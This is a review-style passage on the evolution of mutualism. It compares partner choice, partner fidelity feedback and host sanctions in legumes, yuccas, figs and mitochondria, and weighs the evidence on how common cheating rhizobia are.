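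Competition among flowers also changes how much damage a plant tolerates. Addicott and Csotonyi (2001), in *Competition between mutualists*, studied yuccas with two moth species, one of which lays its eggs through the ovary wall. Flowers with that moth's eggs were more likely to fall if the rest of the plant's flowers held only the second species' eggs. This resembles the conditional sanctions of peas, and a plant with limited resources would show this pattern if it kept its best flowers.

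It is uncertain how strongly all this restrains the moths. *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms* reports that the number of damaged ovules varied considerably among flowers with similar numbers of egg-laying attempts, so the plants' response to damage often did not match the number of eggs in a flower. Egg deaths from dropped flowers were no more frequent on flower stalks where moths had laid more eggs. In several yucca-moth partnerships, the plants do not drop flowers selectively.

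### The exchange of letters

Kiers, Denison, Kawakita and Herre objected to the 2010 argument in a 2011 letter. They pointed out that many hosts have several symbionts at once. A model with one employer and one worker assumes that a host's condition reflects what its partner did, but a legume's condition depends on all its strains together.

Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) answered in *Reply to Kiers et al* that plants are modular and can reduce or withdraw investment in a single shoot, flower or root after damage or a shortage, without doing so elsewhere. This separates the effects of partners that occupy different parts, and the contract model still works if the host can react differently to different partners.

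The answer works for partners in separate modules. It also changes what partner fidelity feedback means, since the simplest version does not require a response to individual partners. A plant that starves its worst nodules treats some partners worse than others, which is what many biologists mean by a sanction.

The same objection included the case of several moths in one yucca flower, where modularity no longer separates the partners. Weyl and colleagues accepted that this is the real difficulty, but replied that a cheating moth reliably loses her eggs if she does enough damage by herself, while a moth that does little damage is safe unless she lays beside a cheater.

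Whether a moth loses her eggs depends on the total damage to the flower, including damage by other moths. Suppose a yucca drops a flower once ten ovules have wounds. A moth that wounds twelve loses her eggs in any flower. One that wounds six keeps hers if she is alone but loses them if she shares the flower with another like her. One that wounds only two loses her eggs if she shares with a moth that wounds eight. The rule therefore reliably destroys only the eggs of the most damaging moths, while it can spare those of a moderately damaging moth and destroy those of a careful one.

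Moths reduce the problem themselves. Pellmyr reports that *T. yuccasella* females leave a scent on flowers where they lay eggs. Later visitors are less likely to use a marked flower, and the second female to lay in one typically makes about half as many attempts as the first. The scent helps a careful moth avoid crowded flowers, but it does not make the plant's response more precise.

In some legumes, the module may be smaller than the nodule. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* found that in nodules containing two strains, a strain's share of the living bacteria increased with its benefit to the plant. If individual plant cells fail when their bacteria supply no nitrogen, as may happen in *Mimosa*, the module could be a single cell. But competition between the strains could also explain the result, so it does not prove that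 the plant distinguished between them.

The second objection was about why hosts respond at all. Kiers and her co-authors saw a host's response as an efficient way to distribute resources among partners of different value, and the change in symbiont fitness as a side effect. Weyl and colleagues agreed and said that this was how they themselves described partner fidelity feedback. They added that showing that cheaters suffer is not enough, because both mechanisms require that.

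On this point the two sides described the same process under different names. The 2010 paper gives good reasons to doubt that legumes and yuccas sacrifice their own interests to punish cheaters, but these plants may still have sanctions in the broader sense, which requires no sacrifice.

The third objection was that the 2010 paper had described the biology of legumes and rhizobia incorrectly, which Weyl and colleagues denied. They argued that feedback explains why plants shut down nodules when soil nitrogen is plentiful. They also noted an unstated assumption in the argon experiment on soybeans that Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues reported in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*. Removing nitrogen gas imitates cheating only if the plant cannot detect the gas itself, because otherwise the plant might be responding to the lack of nitrogen in the air. There is no evidence that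 soybeans can detect nitrogen gas, and later experiments with mutant bacteria in ordinary air found similar responses in peas.

### From general response to specialised sanction

Plants may have first shed unproductive parts to save resources, and selection may later have made this response quicker, harsher or better aimed because of its effect on their partners. Biologists call a trait that later becomes useful for a new purpose a pre-adaptation. If sanctions began this way, the main obstacle in the model by Weyl and colleagues is removed, because the earliest plants to shed idle nodules would have benefited even if doing so did not change the bacteria.

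*Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism* derives sanctions from bargaining over carbon and nitrogen. In that model, the plant rewards better rhizobia more only if they also strengthen its position in bargaining with other nodules. Even when sanctions work on an individual plant, less cooperative strains keep an advantage in the population as a whole. Partner fidelity feedback can maintain the cooperative strains if more cooperative strains also give the plant better alternatives.

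In a reply to critics of their work on cooperation, Ågren, Davies and Foster count an action as enforcement if it evolved "at least in part" because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. A response with an older origin can therefore still count. The definition covers both feeding good partners more and harming bad ones, since the two can have the same effect on which partners spread. Their critics preferred a definition based on force, but Ågren and colleagues pointed out that this would include predators and parasites.

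Under this definition, it is not enough that a response reduces cheating. The reduction must have helped the response to evolve. The following observations would help to tell whether it did:

| Observation | General rule alone | Refined to reduce cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating and an accident cause equal losses | Same response to both | Stronger response to cheating |
| A poor partner is still worth keeping | Host keeps it | Host may cut it off |
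| Related hosts have no partners that can cheat | Similar response | Weaker response or none |

For the first comparison, researchers would need to match the losses closely. Two pea nodules could each deliver half the normal nitrogen, one because its bacteria fix less and the other because the nodule is damaged. A harsher response to the first would mean the plant responds to something besides the amount of nitrogen it receives. Defence proteins like those in barrel medic would count as evidence only if they rose more in the cheater's nodule than in the damaged one.

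The second comparison requires measuring how the response affects the host. Suppose a unit of carbon yields 0.6 units of benefit when sent to a poor nodule and 0.5 in its best alternative use. A plant following its own interest keeps feeding the nodule, because cutting it off would lose 0.1 units of benefit per unit of carbon. A plant that punished to deter cheating would sometimes have to accept such a loss. Peas seem to follow their own interest. Underwood and Poole found that they treat a mediocre strain leniently when it occupies most of their nodules, which makes sense for a plant that needs the nitrogen.

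More precise sanctions are harder to interpret than harsher ones, because a plant that detects poor nodules sooner wastes less carbon. Selection would therefore favour better detection even if it had no effect on the bacteria's evolution. *Managing Friends and Foes* found that aphids weaken sanctions inside mixed nodules, which hints that peas use some of the same mechanisms against pests and poor partners. The finding does not show whether those mechanisms have changed since plants began to use them on rhizobia.

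The best comparison among related hosts comes from figs. In 2016, Jandér and Herre examined why pollen-free wasps leave fewer offspring in four actively pollinated species. If these wasps could not start galls, the swollen flowers in which larvae grow, unpollinated figs should have contained fewer galls. The number of galls did not differ significantly on six of nine trees and differed only slightly on the other three. Many more larvae died partway through development in the unpollinated figs, and the survivors were often smaller in earlier measurements. In *Ficus nymphaeifolia*, the walls of unpollinated figs also weighed about 30% less.

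The tree could have poisoned the larvae or sent less food to the whole fig. Jandér and Herre prefer the second explanation because it accounts for the results more simply and matches what other plants do. The mechanism therefore looks like an ordinary adjustment of resources, as a pre-adaptation would. The fig's lighter wall is not decisive by itself, since a fig without seeds might need less wall.

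Yet not all figs make this adjustment. In two passively pollinated species, few larvae died, and pollination did not affect the number. We would expect this if trees evolved the response where wasps can save effort by not pollinating. But passively pollinated figs almost always receive pollen, so their trees would also rarely save resources by neglecting unpollinated figs. Six species are too few to tell whether the response evolved to punish cheating or to avoid waste, because passively pollinated species have little of either.

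Yuccas offer a similar opportunity. According to Pellmyr, hummingbirds, and probably bats, pollinate their relative *Hesperaloe*. If *Hesperaloe* drops flowers after the same small wounds as *Yucca filamentosa*, moths would not be needed to explain the response. If yuccas drop flowers after much less damage than *Hesperaloe* does, selection by moths becomes more plausible. The ancestors of *Hesperaloe* may also have had yucca moths, so researchers would need to include more distant relatives, such as agaves, to learn how the plants responded to wounds before the moths arrived.

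Refinement also requires a continuing supply of cheaters. If a sanction that reduced the host's own fitness permanently eliminated cheaters, selection would stop maintaining it. Partner choice similarly undermines itself in Foster and Kokko's model unless new cheaters keep arising.

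## Telling the mechanisms apart in hard cases

Biologists who agree about what a plant does to a poor partner can still disagree about whether to call it partner choice or partner fidelity feedback, because they classify cases by different criteria.

### Automatic, specific or selective

Sachs and colleagues distinguished partner fidelity feedback from partner choice by whether the benefit returns to a cooperator automatically or because its partner recognises and responds to it. Shou objects that "automatic" and "passive" have no agreed meaning. A biochemist might call a process passive if it uses no energy, and a geneticist might do so if it needs no genes. Her engineered yeast are a clear case of feedback, since a green cell's lysine feeds whichever cells are close to it. But green cells take in adenine through transport proteins and grow only if enough arrives, so one could describe them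 as recognising and responding to good partners. The criterion allows this reading, though Shou calls it somewhat absurd.

Two years earlier, Momeni and colleagues, including Shou, had described partner choice as using active mechanisms that a mutation or a drug could disrupt. That criterion alone doesn't distinguish partner choice from partner fidelity feedback, because a mutation that stopped yeast from taking up adenine would disrupt the feedback too. Repeated meetings don't distinguish them either. Only feedback requires them, but partner choice can also lead to them, as when a client fish picks a good cleaner and keeps going back.

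Under the specificity test, a response counts as feedback if any similar setback would trigger it. *Economic game theory for mutualism and cooperation* (Archetti, Scheuring and colleagues, 2011) reviews the theory behind the test and contrasts feedback with host sanctions. Shou instead contrasts feedback with partner choice, a category in which Sachs and colleagues had included sanctions. One advantage of the test is that experimenters can carry it out, as they did by wounding yucca flowers by hand.

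Shou objects that a plant that evolved to detect cheaters would probably connect the new signal to an existing stress response. Suppose a yucca dropped flowers after wounds and also after detecting some chemical that only cheating moths leave behind. Hand-made wounds would still make it drop flowers, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it could not detect cheaters. To find the second trigger, the experimenter would have to expose unwounded flowers to the chemical.

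Her own proposal starts by defining a participant, or "entity", as a biological structure with a boundary, whose parts are physically or chemically tied together so that it can be born, grow, survive or die separately from similar structures. A yucca is an entity, and so is each of its flowers, because the plant can drop one flower and keep the next. A flower together with the larvae inside it is also an entity, as are a cell, a mitochondrion and an ant colony. A clump of trees in a forest of similar trees is not, because the trees compete with those outside the clump just as they compete with one another.

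In partner choice, an entity directs more benefit to cooperative partners than to cheating ones even though the two are "spatially equivalent", meaning that it would have treated them equally had they been identical. Partner fidelity feedback involves no such discrimination. Benefits go to whoever is nearby, and cooperators gain only through chance differences between groups.

A response can depend on how partners behave without being partner choice. In proportional tit for tat, a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its partners that cooperated in the previous round. If three of four partners cooperated, it has a 75% chance of cooperating next time, and the defector benefits as much as the other three. Shou classes this as feedback because the player does not distinguish between partners in the same group.

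### Four cases

The table applies the three criteria to the same cases. Biologists have argued most about the first two cases. The specificity test results for the fish and the mitochondria come from extending the test by analogy.

| Case | Automatic or conditional? | Specific to cheating? | Selective among equally accessible partners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yucca drops a flower | Choice | Feedback | Choice by the plant, feedback in the flower |
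| A legume starves a nodule | Choice | Feedback, on most of the evidence | Choice by the plant, feedback in the nodule |
| A client fish returns to one cleaner | Choice | Choice, if cheating is what drives it away | Choice by the client, which can lead to feedback |
| Mitochondria compete inside a cell | Feedback | Feedback | Both, at different levels |

The first two criteria lead to opposite conclusions about the two plants. A legume treats its nodules differently according to what they supply, so its response is conditional. But it also shuts down working nodules when the soil has plenty of nitrogen, so the response is not specific to cheating. Both observations are correct, so more data on nodules would not make the criteria agree.

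Under Shou's definition, unlike the others, a client fish is choosing a partner only if it has access to more than one cleaning station. This includes a visiting client with two stations in easy reach but excludes a resident with access to only one, even if the resident returns to the same cleaner just as faithfully.

Mitochondria are the most complicated case. Serving the cell slows a mitochondrial genome's own copying, because reading its genes and copying them compete for the same protein. Sachs and colleagues treated the partnership as feedback between an animal and its mitochondria, since an animal full of defective ones leaves fewer young. Shou finds selection against defective genomes at three lower levels as well:

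- **Inside a mitochondrion.** In developing fruit fly eggs, mitochondria with mostly working genomes multiply faster than those with mostly defective ones. Defective genomes may leave a mitochondrion unable to import the proteins it needs to copy its DNA. This is feedback between a mitochondrion and its genomes.
- **Among the mitochondria in a cell.** Cells can digest defective mitochondria and keep working ones. A fly's egg cell also receives mitochondria from neighbouring nurse cells, and only those that function well reach the bridge between the cells. This is choice by the cell.
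- **Among cells.** Some mutations in mitochondrial DNA make mammalian cells stop dividing or kill themselves, which destroys the defective genomes too. This is feedback between a cell and its mitochondria.

A cell digests some mitochondria and spares others within equal reach, but under the specificity test this response would still count as feedback, because cheating is not its only trigger. Shou cites work by Kim and Lemasters in which cells digested individual mitochondria that light had damaged, and fertilised eggs use the same process to remove the father's mitochondria.

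### One event at two levels

James Bull, who introduced the term "partner-choice" with Rice in 1991, described a hypothetical case in his pre-publication review of Shou's paper, one he had discussed with Joel Sachs. Bacteria colonise separate patches of a plant's roots. If they supply enough nitrogen, the plant cells in the patch multiply and automatically feed them, and the patch becomes a nodule. If they do not, the plant cells die and the bacteria die with them. This is feedback within each patch, but it is also partner choice, because the plant as a whole has given more to the cooperative bacteria. Shou agreed, and her account of the yucca has the same structure.

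A worked example shows how the two descriptions fit together. Suppose a yucca has ten flowers with ten moth eggs in each. Half of all the eggs come from careful moths and half from damaging ones, and the plant keeps the five flowers with the least damage. Which eggs survive depends on how the moths have distributed them:

| Careful moths' eggs in each flower | Careful moths' eggs that survive | Damaging moths' eggs that survive |
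|---|---|---|
| 10 in five flowers, 0 in the other five | 100% | 0% |
| 8 in five flowers, 2 in the other five | 80% | 20% |
| 5 in every flower | 50% | 50% |

The plant follows the same rule in every row. In the first two rows it favours the offspring of careful moths, so the plant as a whole makes a choice. No single flower does, because all the eggs in a flower live or die together. The plant can favour careful moths only as far as its flowers differ in how many of those moths' eggs they hold, and feedback requires this variation among groups. In the last row the flowers do not vary in this way, so the plant cannot choose. Mixed nodules have the same effect in a legume that cannot penalise individual cells.

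Partner choice by the yucca and partner fidelity feedback in its flowers are two labels for the same event, so Shou warns against counting it twice. A model that added a benefit from each would overstate how strongly the plant restrains its moths.

### What the proposal leaves open

Shou's proposal settles the argument over whether yuccas, figs and legumes show partner choice or feedback, because each side was describing a different level. Luke McNally, the other reviewer, asked for an experiment that would distinguish the two in fig trees. Shou replied that choice by the tree is identical to feedback in the figs, so no experiment could separate them. The proposal does not address whether the response evolved to punish cheaters, which is the question the specificity test is meant to answer.

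Researchers can test her definition of choice where they control who is near whom. They can place good and poor partners at equal distances, or mix them thoroughly, and see which receive more. To measure feedback, they can compare how cooperators fare in structured and mixed environments. If the organism chooses by sensing which direction a benefit comes from, mixing would disrupt both choice and feedback, so the researchers would first have to disable choice with a mutation.

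These tests are harder on a whole plant. A yucca flower's position also affects whether it falls, so eggs in different flowers don't have quite the same chance of surviving. An experimenter would have to balance flower position before attributing a difference in survival to the moths.

There is also no way yet to separate the mechanisms' contributions. The reviewers suggested rewriting the Price equation with separate terms for choice and feedback, but Shou found no biologically meaningful way to do it. Choice can make groups differ more, which affects the equation's first term, and reduce cheaters' advantage within a group, which affects the second. How long groups last also affects both terms.

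McNally thought the scheme's strength was that it separated demography, such as who lives near whom, from plasticity, the ability to respond to circumstances. Shou disagreed, because a yeast cell that grows well beside a cooperator and poorly beside a cheater is also responding to its circumstances. Her definitions have not replaced the older ones. Grasso and colleagues, for example, still used the 2004 definition of feedback in 2025.

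### Placing relationships on axes

A different approach is to describe a relationship by its measurable features without first deciding which mechanism maintains it. Khadempour, in *A new conceptual framework for host-microbe symbiosis*, proposes three axes that together form a cube:

| Axis | One end | Middle | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness effects | Both partners benefit | One benefits, the other is unaffected | One benefits, the other is harmed |
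| Partner fidelity | Obligate: the partners are always together | Facultative | Transient: they meet by chance |
| Transmission | From parent to offspring | Between hosts of the same species | From the environment or a carrier such as a mosquito |

Khadempour uses "partner fidelity" to mean how much the partners depend on each other, which does not imply that any benefit returns to a cooperator. Khadempour also separates transmission between hosts from acquisition from the environment, whereas many biologists call both horizontal transmission.

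A relationship's position in the cube changes with circumstances, so it occupies a cloud. Aphids and their inherited bacteria, *Buchnera*, would be almost a dot in the corner for obligate, inherited mutualisms. Barrel medic and its rhizobia would form a flattened disc, because the plant always gets its bacteria from the environment, but how much it benefits from them and how much it needs them vary with conditions such as soil nitrogen. Some relationships would need two clouds. For example, a mutation at a single locus can turn the fungus *Colletotrichum magna* from a plant pathogen into a mutualist, with no stage in between.

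Dependence can also differ between partners. Corals need their algae, but the algae can live without corals, so anyone drawing a cube has to specify whose dependence it shows.

The positions are still hypothetical, and there is no standard way to score them. With scores, biologists could ask whether inheriting symbionts leads to mutualism or the reverse. Khadempour also proposes that obligate symbionts acquired from the environment must have a dormant stage. That makes sense for a virus that persists outside its host, but counting carriers as part of the environment creates exceptions, such as malaria parasites, which reproduce inside mosquitoes.

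The cube is more useful for comparing relationships than for predicting whether cheaters will spread, because its axes don't include how many strains share a host or whether the host treats them differently. A legume with one strain and a legume with ten could have the same position in the cube, although a strain may benefit from withholding nitrogen only in the legume with ten.

### When the wrong label gives the wrong prediction

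Some bacteria carry genes for a toxin and its antidote. When they become crowded, a few burst and release the toxin, which kills competitors that lack the antidote. Shou treats these bacteria as cooperators and the faster-growing bacteria without the genes as cheaters. In her example, whenever the population reaches 250, a tenth of the cooperators burst and each kills two cheaters. If there are 210 cooperators and 40 cheaters, 21 burst, which is enough to kill every cheater. If there are 50 cooperators and 200 cheaters, 5 burst and kill 10, so the cooperators lose 10% of their number and the cheaters only 5%.

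With these numbers, the cheaters lose the larger share only if cooperators make up more than a third of the population, and the cheaters' faster growth raises that threshold. In a mixed liquid, partner choice acts alone, since the toxin kills cheaters but spares cooperators equally within its reach. In a structured environment, feedback acts too, and Chao and Levin found in experiments that toxin producers could then increase even from very low numbers. Partner choice explains why cooperators that are already common can withstand stirring, and feedback explains why rare ones can spread in a structured environment, so classing the case as either mechanism alone would lead to wrong predictions.

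In legumes, whether feedback acts through the whole plant or through each nodule matters as much as what the mechanism is called. Sharp and Foster found that feedback weakens as relatedness falls, while Weyl and colleagues concluded that it can stabilise a mutualism even when each host acquires its symbionts afresh. These conclusions are compatible if the feedback acts at different levels. On a plant with many strains, relatedness is low across the roots but usually high inside each nodule. If the benefit returned only through the health of the whole plant, adding strains would favour cheaters. But if it returns through each nodule, the number of strains on the plant matters much less than how often they share a nodule.

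Shou's most practical example is a woman who carries a mixture of working and defective mitochondrial genomes and wants to know how ill her children might be. If selection acted against defective genomes only through the harm they did to whole people, her children would on average be at least as badly affected as she is. Selection among her egg cells improves that forecast. Suppose her eggs are divided equally among those with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% defective genomes. The average is 50%, but if the eggs with 80% die, the average among the rest is 40%. The actual improvement depends on how reliably such eggs die, which is still uncertain.

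## How common cheaters are

Many soils contain rhizobia that fix little or no nitrogen, and some biologists see this as a sign that cheating is common. Others have looked for cheaters among such strains and found hardly any. Much of the disagreement is about what makes a strain a cheater.

### Two conditions

Under the definition in *Cheaters must prosper*, a cheater has higher fitness than the average symbiont in its population and leaves its host with lower fitness than the average host. Both conditions have to hold:

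| | Host does better than average | Host does worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Symbiont does better than average | Successful cooperator | Cheater |
| Symbiont does worse than average | Cooperator that loses to its rivals | Ineffective partner |

A strain that stops fixing nitrogen harms the plant, but it is ineffective rather than a cheater if sanctions leave it with fewer descendants than its rivals.

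Cheating looks far more common if any failure to reciprocate counts as cheating. *The Hole Truth*, a paper about bumblebees that rob flowers of nectar, describes individuals that do not reciprocate as ubiquitous. To show that the bees are cheaters in the strict sense, researchers would have to find that robbers raise more offspring than the average bee and that the plants they rob reproduce less than average.

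Grasso and colleagues applied the strict definition to their model of trade between a plant and a fungus. In many of their simulations, neither partner could benefit itself and harm the other by changing what it exchanged, so cheating was impossible.

### Poor partners in the wild

Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues (2019), in *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia*, looked for strict cheaters among the rhizobia of *Acmispon strigosus*, a small legume native to the south-western United States. They tested 30 strains from six wild populations in California, each by itself on five kinds of host, two of them from the strain's own site, using 852 plants in total. Four strains formed no nodules. With the other 26, plants from the strain's own site grew on average to 7.5 times the weight of plants without bacteria.

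Plants with strain 155 grew to only 1.6 times the weight of plants without bacteria, and it was the only strain the researchers classed as ineffective. But its nodules were small, and it did not qualify as a cheater. Strain 156, from the same site, did qualify. Plants with this strain grew to three times the weight of plants without bacteria, which is less than half the usual benefit. Its nodules had nearly twice the average total mass, and it was more common at its site than the average strain. A strain can therefore be a cheater even if the plant does much better with it than without bacteria.

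Across all 26 strains, those that helped the plant less were more common at their own sites, which Gano-Cohen and colleagues interpret as selection for cheating. The link was weak and barely statistically significant, with the benefit to the plant explaining only 16–18% of the variation in how common strains were. Less helpful strains did not have heavier nodules, so they may have become common for some other reason, such as surviving better in the soil. The researchers also note that plant growth in these conditions does not reliably predict seed production, so it is an uncertain measure of host fitness.

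Porter and Simms (2014), in *Selection for cheating across disparate environments in the legume‐rhizobium mutualism*, found a more consistent pattern in another species of rhizobia, *Ensifer medicae*. Strains that helped the plant less had larger nodules on average across 18 host lines. But each plant had only one strain, so the plant could not favour a better one. The experiment shows that a strain can gain by helping less when the plant has no alternative, but not that it would still gain in competition with better strains.

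Some rhizobia also carry genes that could help them cheat. In certain strains, the gene *hrrP* blocks nitrogen fixation while the bacteria form 5–10 times as many nodules. But Wendlandt, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiating mutualism*, found that the gene's effects in natural strains ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative and varied with the host and the year. A strain that carries the gene is therefore not necessarily a cheater.

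### How often cooperation breaks down

*Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation* (Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger survey, which tested 85 strains from ten sites along 700 kilometres of California. Seventy-three strains fixed nitrogen and helped the plant grow, six ineffective strains formed nodules but did not help it through nitrogen fixation, and six failed to form nodules reliably. The researchers inferred from the strains' family tree that rhizobia had lost the ability to help this plant at least three or four separate times. However, up to three of the six ineffective strains may instead descend from non-nodulating bacteria that recently acquired the genes to form nodules.

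The ineffective strains appeared only at the tips of the tree, so none seems to have founded a long-lasting lineage. Strains that helped the plant more also tended to have larger nodules. Both findings fit a balance in which mutation keeps producing ineffective strains and selection keeps removing them. Their share of the population then settles at

rate at which mutation produces them ÷ their fitness disadvantage.

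Suppose one bacterium in a thousand loses the ability to fix nitrogen in each generation. If non-fixers leave half as many descendants as fixers, they will make up 0.2% of the population. If they leave only 2% fewer, they will make up 5%, even though none of them is a cheater. Selection could be this weak if non-fixers often escape sanctions by sharing nodules with better strains.

The researchers chose strains to represent different sites and branches of the family tree, so the survey cannot show how common ineffective strains are in the field. Still, in *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant*, Yoder (2020) points out that a strong majority of the strains helped the plant, which is consistent with hosts keeping the mutualism under control. The researchers leave open how often ineffective strains outdo cooperative ones.

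### Evidence that cheaters are rare

In 2012, Friesen combined data from many legume experiments and found that strains that helped their plants more also tended to have a greater total mass of nodules. *Scent of a Symbiont* similarly reports from studies of mutants that many mutations that harm the plant also make the bacteria less competitive, and that mutations that benefit the bacteria at the plant's expense are rare. In a metabolic model of barrel medic and its rhizobia, however, adding nodules made the plant grow more only up to a certain number, beyond which it grew less and the partners' interests no longer coincided.

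Gano-Cohen and colleagues object that most of Friesen's data came from plants and bacteria that do not occur together in nature, so the bacteria had no opportunity to evolve ways of exploiting those hosts. The objection is reasonable, but their own experiment with local plants found no link in either direction between a strain's benefit to the plant and the mass of its nodules.

Frederickson, one of the researchers behind the employment-contract model, has questioned how much cheating matters in nature. If cheaters regularly displaced cooperators, many mutualisms should have collapsed or turned into parasitism. *互惠合作系统的非对称性和不确定性*, a review of unequal relationships between hosts and symbionts, cites her 2013 and 2017 papers in concluding that such breakdowns are not widespread. The review lists a few fig wasps and yucca moths that descend from pollinators but exploit their hosts, and finds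 "no unequivocal examples" of comparable cheaters among rhizobia or cleaner fish.

A mutualism's survival shows that cheaters have not taken over, but they could still be present. According to *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, cheaters and cooperators can coexist over long evolutionary periods. Mutualisms that collapsed long ago would be harder to find, so a survey of living ones would undercount failures.

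*Cheaters must prosper* found many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data showing that any were cheaters, partly because few studies had measured the fitness of both partners. *Community interactions among microbes give rise to host-microbiome mutualisms* measured the fitness of both duckweed, a small floating plant, and its bacteria. Plant and bacterial fitness rose together in both populations studied, and no strain met the conditions for cheating, even though the researchers had not selected beneficial strains.

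### One strain at a time or several together

Researchers often give each plant a single strain. This can make cooperation look more advantageous than it is in the wild, because no competing strains share the benefit of a good strain's help.

Suppose a plant reaches a size of 10 with a fixing strain, 4 with a non-fixing strain and 7 with equal amounts of both. It gives its bacteria a tenth of its size in resources, and fixation uses up 20% of what a strain receives. The resources each strain has left for reproduction are:

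| | Fixing strain | Non-fixing strain |
|---|---|---|
| Each strain on its own plant | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both on one plant, no sanctions | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Both on one plant, sanctions halve the non-fixer's supplies | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The nitrogen-fixing strain does better than the non-fixer when each has its own plant, but the non-fixer would outcompete it on a shared plant that did not impose sanctions. Testing strains separately therefore cannot show whether a plant imposes sanctions. It would also miss conditional sanctioning, in which a plant sanctions a mediocre strain only when a better one is present.

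Batstone, Burghardt and Heath (2022), in *Phenotypic and genomic signatures of interspecies cooperation and conflict*, used both methods with rhizobia from Spain and France. They grew 191 strains separately on two lines of barrel medic, then gave plants of the same lines a mixture of 89 of those strains. They sequenced DNA from the nodules to measure how much each strain's share had changed among the bacteria that could still reproduce.

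A strain's performance when grown alone poorly predicted its success in the mixture. On one plant line, strains that formed larger nodules when alone did better in the mixture, while those that formed more nodules did slightly worse. On the other line, neither nodule size nor number predicted success. Strains with larger nodules also tended to form fewer, so whether a strain appears to be a cheater can depend on whether a researcher measures nodule size or number.

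Even so, Batstone and colleagues found little sign of conflict between plants and bacteria. Genetic variants that affected the fitness of both partners tended to help both or harm both, including when the researchers measured the bacteria's success in the mixture. This is better evidence that cheaters are rare than a positive correlation from single-strain tests, because all the strains in the mixture shared the same plants. But the researchers measured the benefit to the plant only in the single-strain experiments and did not follow the bacteria back into the soil.

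Strains can also affect one another directly. Granada Agudelo, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness*, compared rhizobia alone and in pairs on *Mimosa pudica* and found that interactions between strains often changed their fitness. A strain could therefore outcompete a better fixer for reasons other than withholding nitrogen.

### Why choosy hosts need poor partners

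Choosy hosts tend to remove the poor partners that make choosing worthwhile. Foster and Kokko modelled this problem in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* by letting host choosiness and cooperation in both partners evolve together.

In one model, a symbiont's cooperation, *b*, ranges from 0 to 1, and a host's choosiness, *c*, ranges from 0 to 3. The help a symbiont receives from a host is proportional to e^(*bc*). A full cooperator receives about 2.7 times as much help as a symbiont that gives nothing if *c* is 1, and about 20 times as much if *c* is 3. Choosing uses up some of the host's resources and can harm the symbionts as a group.

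In this simulation, choice and cooperation both spread at first. Once nearly all the symbionts cooperated, choosy hosts were at a disadvantage and choice disappeared. The symbionts then stopped cooperating, and so did the hosts. Choosing never reduced the hosts' average fitness by more than 5%, and the reduction was below 2% when the symbionts' cooperation collapsed.

A steady arrival of symbionts from a more varied population could prevent the collapse:

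| Newcomers among symbionts in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Cooperation disappears |
| 1 in 10,000 | Choice and cooperation rise and fall in cycles |
| 1 in 100 | Choice and cooperation persist |

Mutation had the same effect as immigration when a tenth of the symbionts became slightly less cooperative in each generation. A calculation shows why. If a poor partner lowers a host's fitness by 20%, and choosing partners avoids this loss but lowers fitness by 1%, choosing is worthwhile when more than 5% of available partners are poor.

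Foster and Kokko call the less cooperative symbionts cheaters. But choosy hosts can leave these symbionts with lower fitness than cooperators, and under the strict definition they are then ineffective partners rather than cheaters. Partner choice needs a supply of poor partners, but those partners don't have to do well. Ineffective mutants could provide that supply, as could the continuing evolution of signals in Yoder and Tiffin's model. Strict cheaters could therefore be rare even if hosts have to keep choosing.

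A similar puzzle arises in species where females choose mates for their genes, because the females' preferences should eventually leave little genetic variation among males. Foster and Kokko suspect that choice is easier to maintain in mutualisms, because the host gains direct benefits such as nutrients. A host can benefit from avoiding a symbiont that provides little because of poor conditions, even if the symbiont's genes are as good as any other's.

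The problem would also be smaller if choosing did not reduce a host's fitness. Simonsen and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Standing genetic variation in host preference for mutualist microbial symbionts*, found genetic differences in how strongly hosts avoided an exploitative partner, but no evidence that avoiding it lowered their fitness. But a reduction of 1% or 2% would be hard to detect, and a reduction that small can eliminate choice in Foster and Kokko's model.

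### What would settle the question

Recent field evidence shows that poor partners can become common. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) gave clover plants soil from plots in Michigan, half of which had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years. They tracked versions of a plasmid, a separate piece of DNA that carries the symbiosis genes of the bacteria in clover's root nodules. One version associated with poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules of plants given fertilised soil as in those of plants given unfertilised soil. This version evidently did well in fertilised soil, but the bacteria may not have gained anything by helping clover less. Other genes on the plasmid, or elsewhere in the bacteria that carried it, could explain its spread.

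To find out how common cheaters are, researchers would need to measure the fitness of both partners for a random sample of strains from one place. They could grow a mixture of these strains with local plants in local soil and track each strain's share over several years, both in nodules and in the soil between hosts. They can already track dozens of strains at once by sequencing. To measure a strain's effect on the plants, they could leave it out of some mixtures and compare how many seeds the plants produce.

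For each strain that harmed its hosts and still prospered, researchers would also need to know whether it prospered because it fixed less nitrogen. They could compare it with a copy altered to fix more. If the copy left fewer descendants in the same mixture, the original strain was benefiting from fixing less, whereas if the copy left more, the original was succeeding despite its poor fixation.

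## What happens when the host needs its partner less

A legume in poor soil depends on rhizobia for nitrogen, but in fertilised soil it can take up nitrate through its roots. The bacteria may fix as much nitrogen as before, but it now benefits the plant less. Biologists describe such shifts as movement along the mutualism–parasitism continuum, which runs from relationships in which both partners gain to those in which one gains at the other's expense. According to *The costs and benefits of symbiotic interactions*, a mutualism turns into parasitism when the costs of the association exceed its benefits.

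Suppose a plant supplies its nodules with carbon that could have provided 3 units of growth. In return, a good strain provides 10 units of nitrogen and a mediocre strain provides 6. The richer the soil, the less the plant grows from each of these units:

| Growth from each unit of nitrogen | Plant's net gain with the good strain | Plant's net gain with the mediocre strain | Difference between strains |
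|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.4 |

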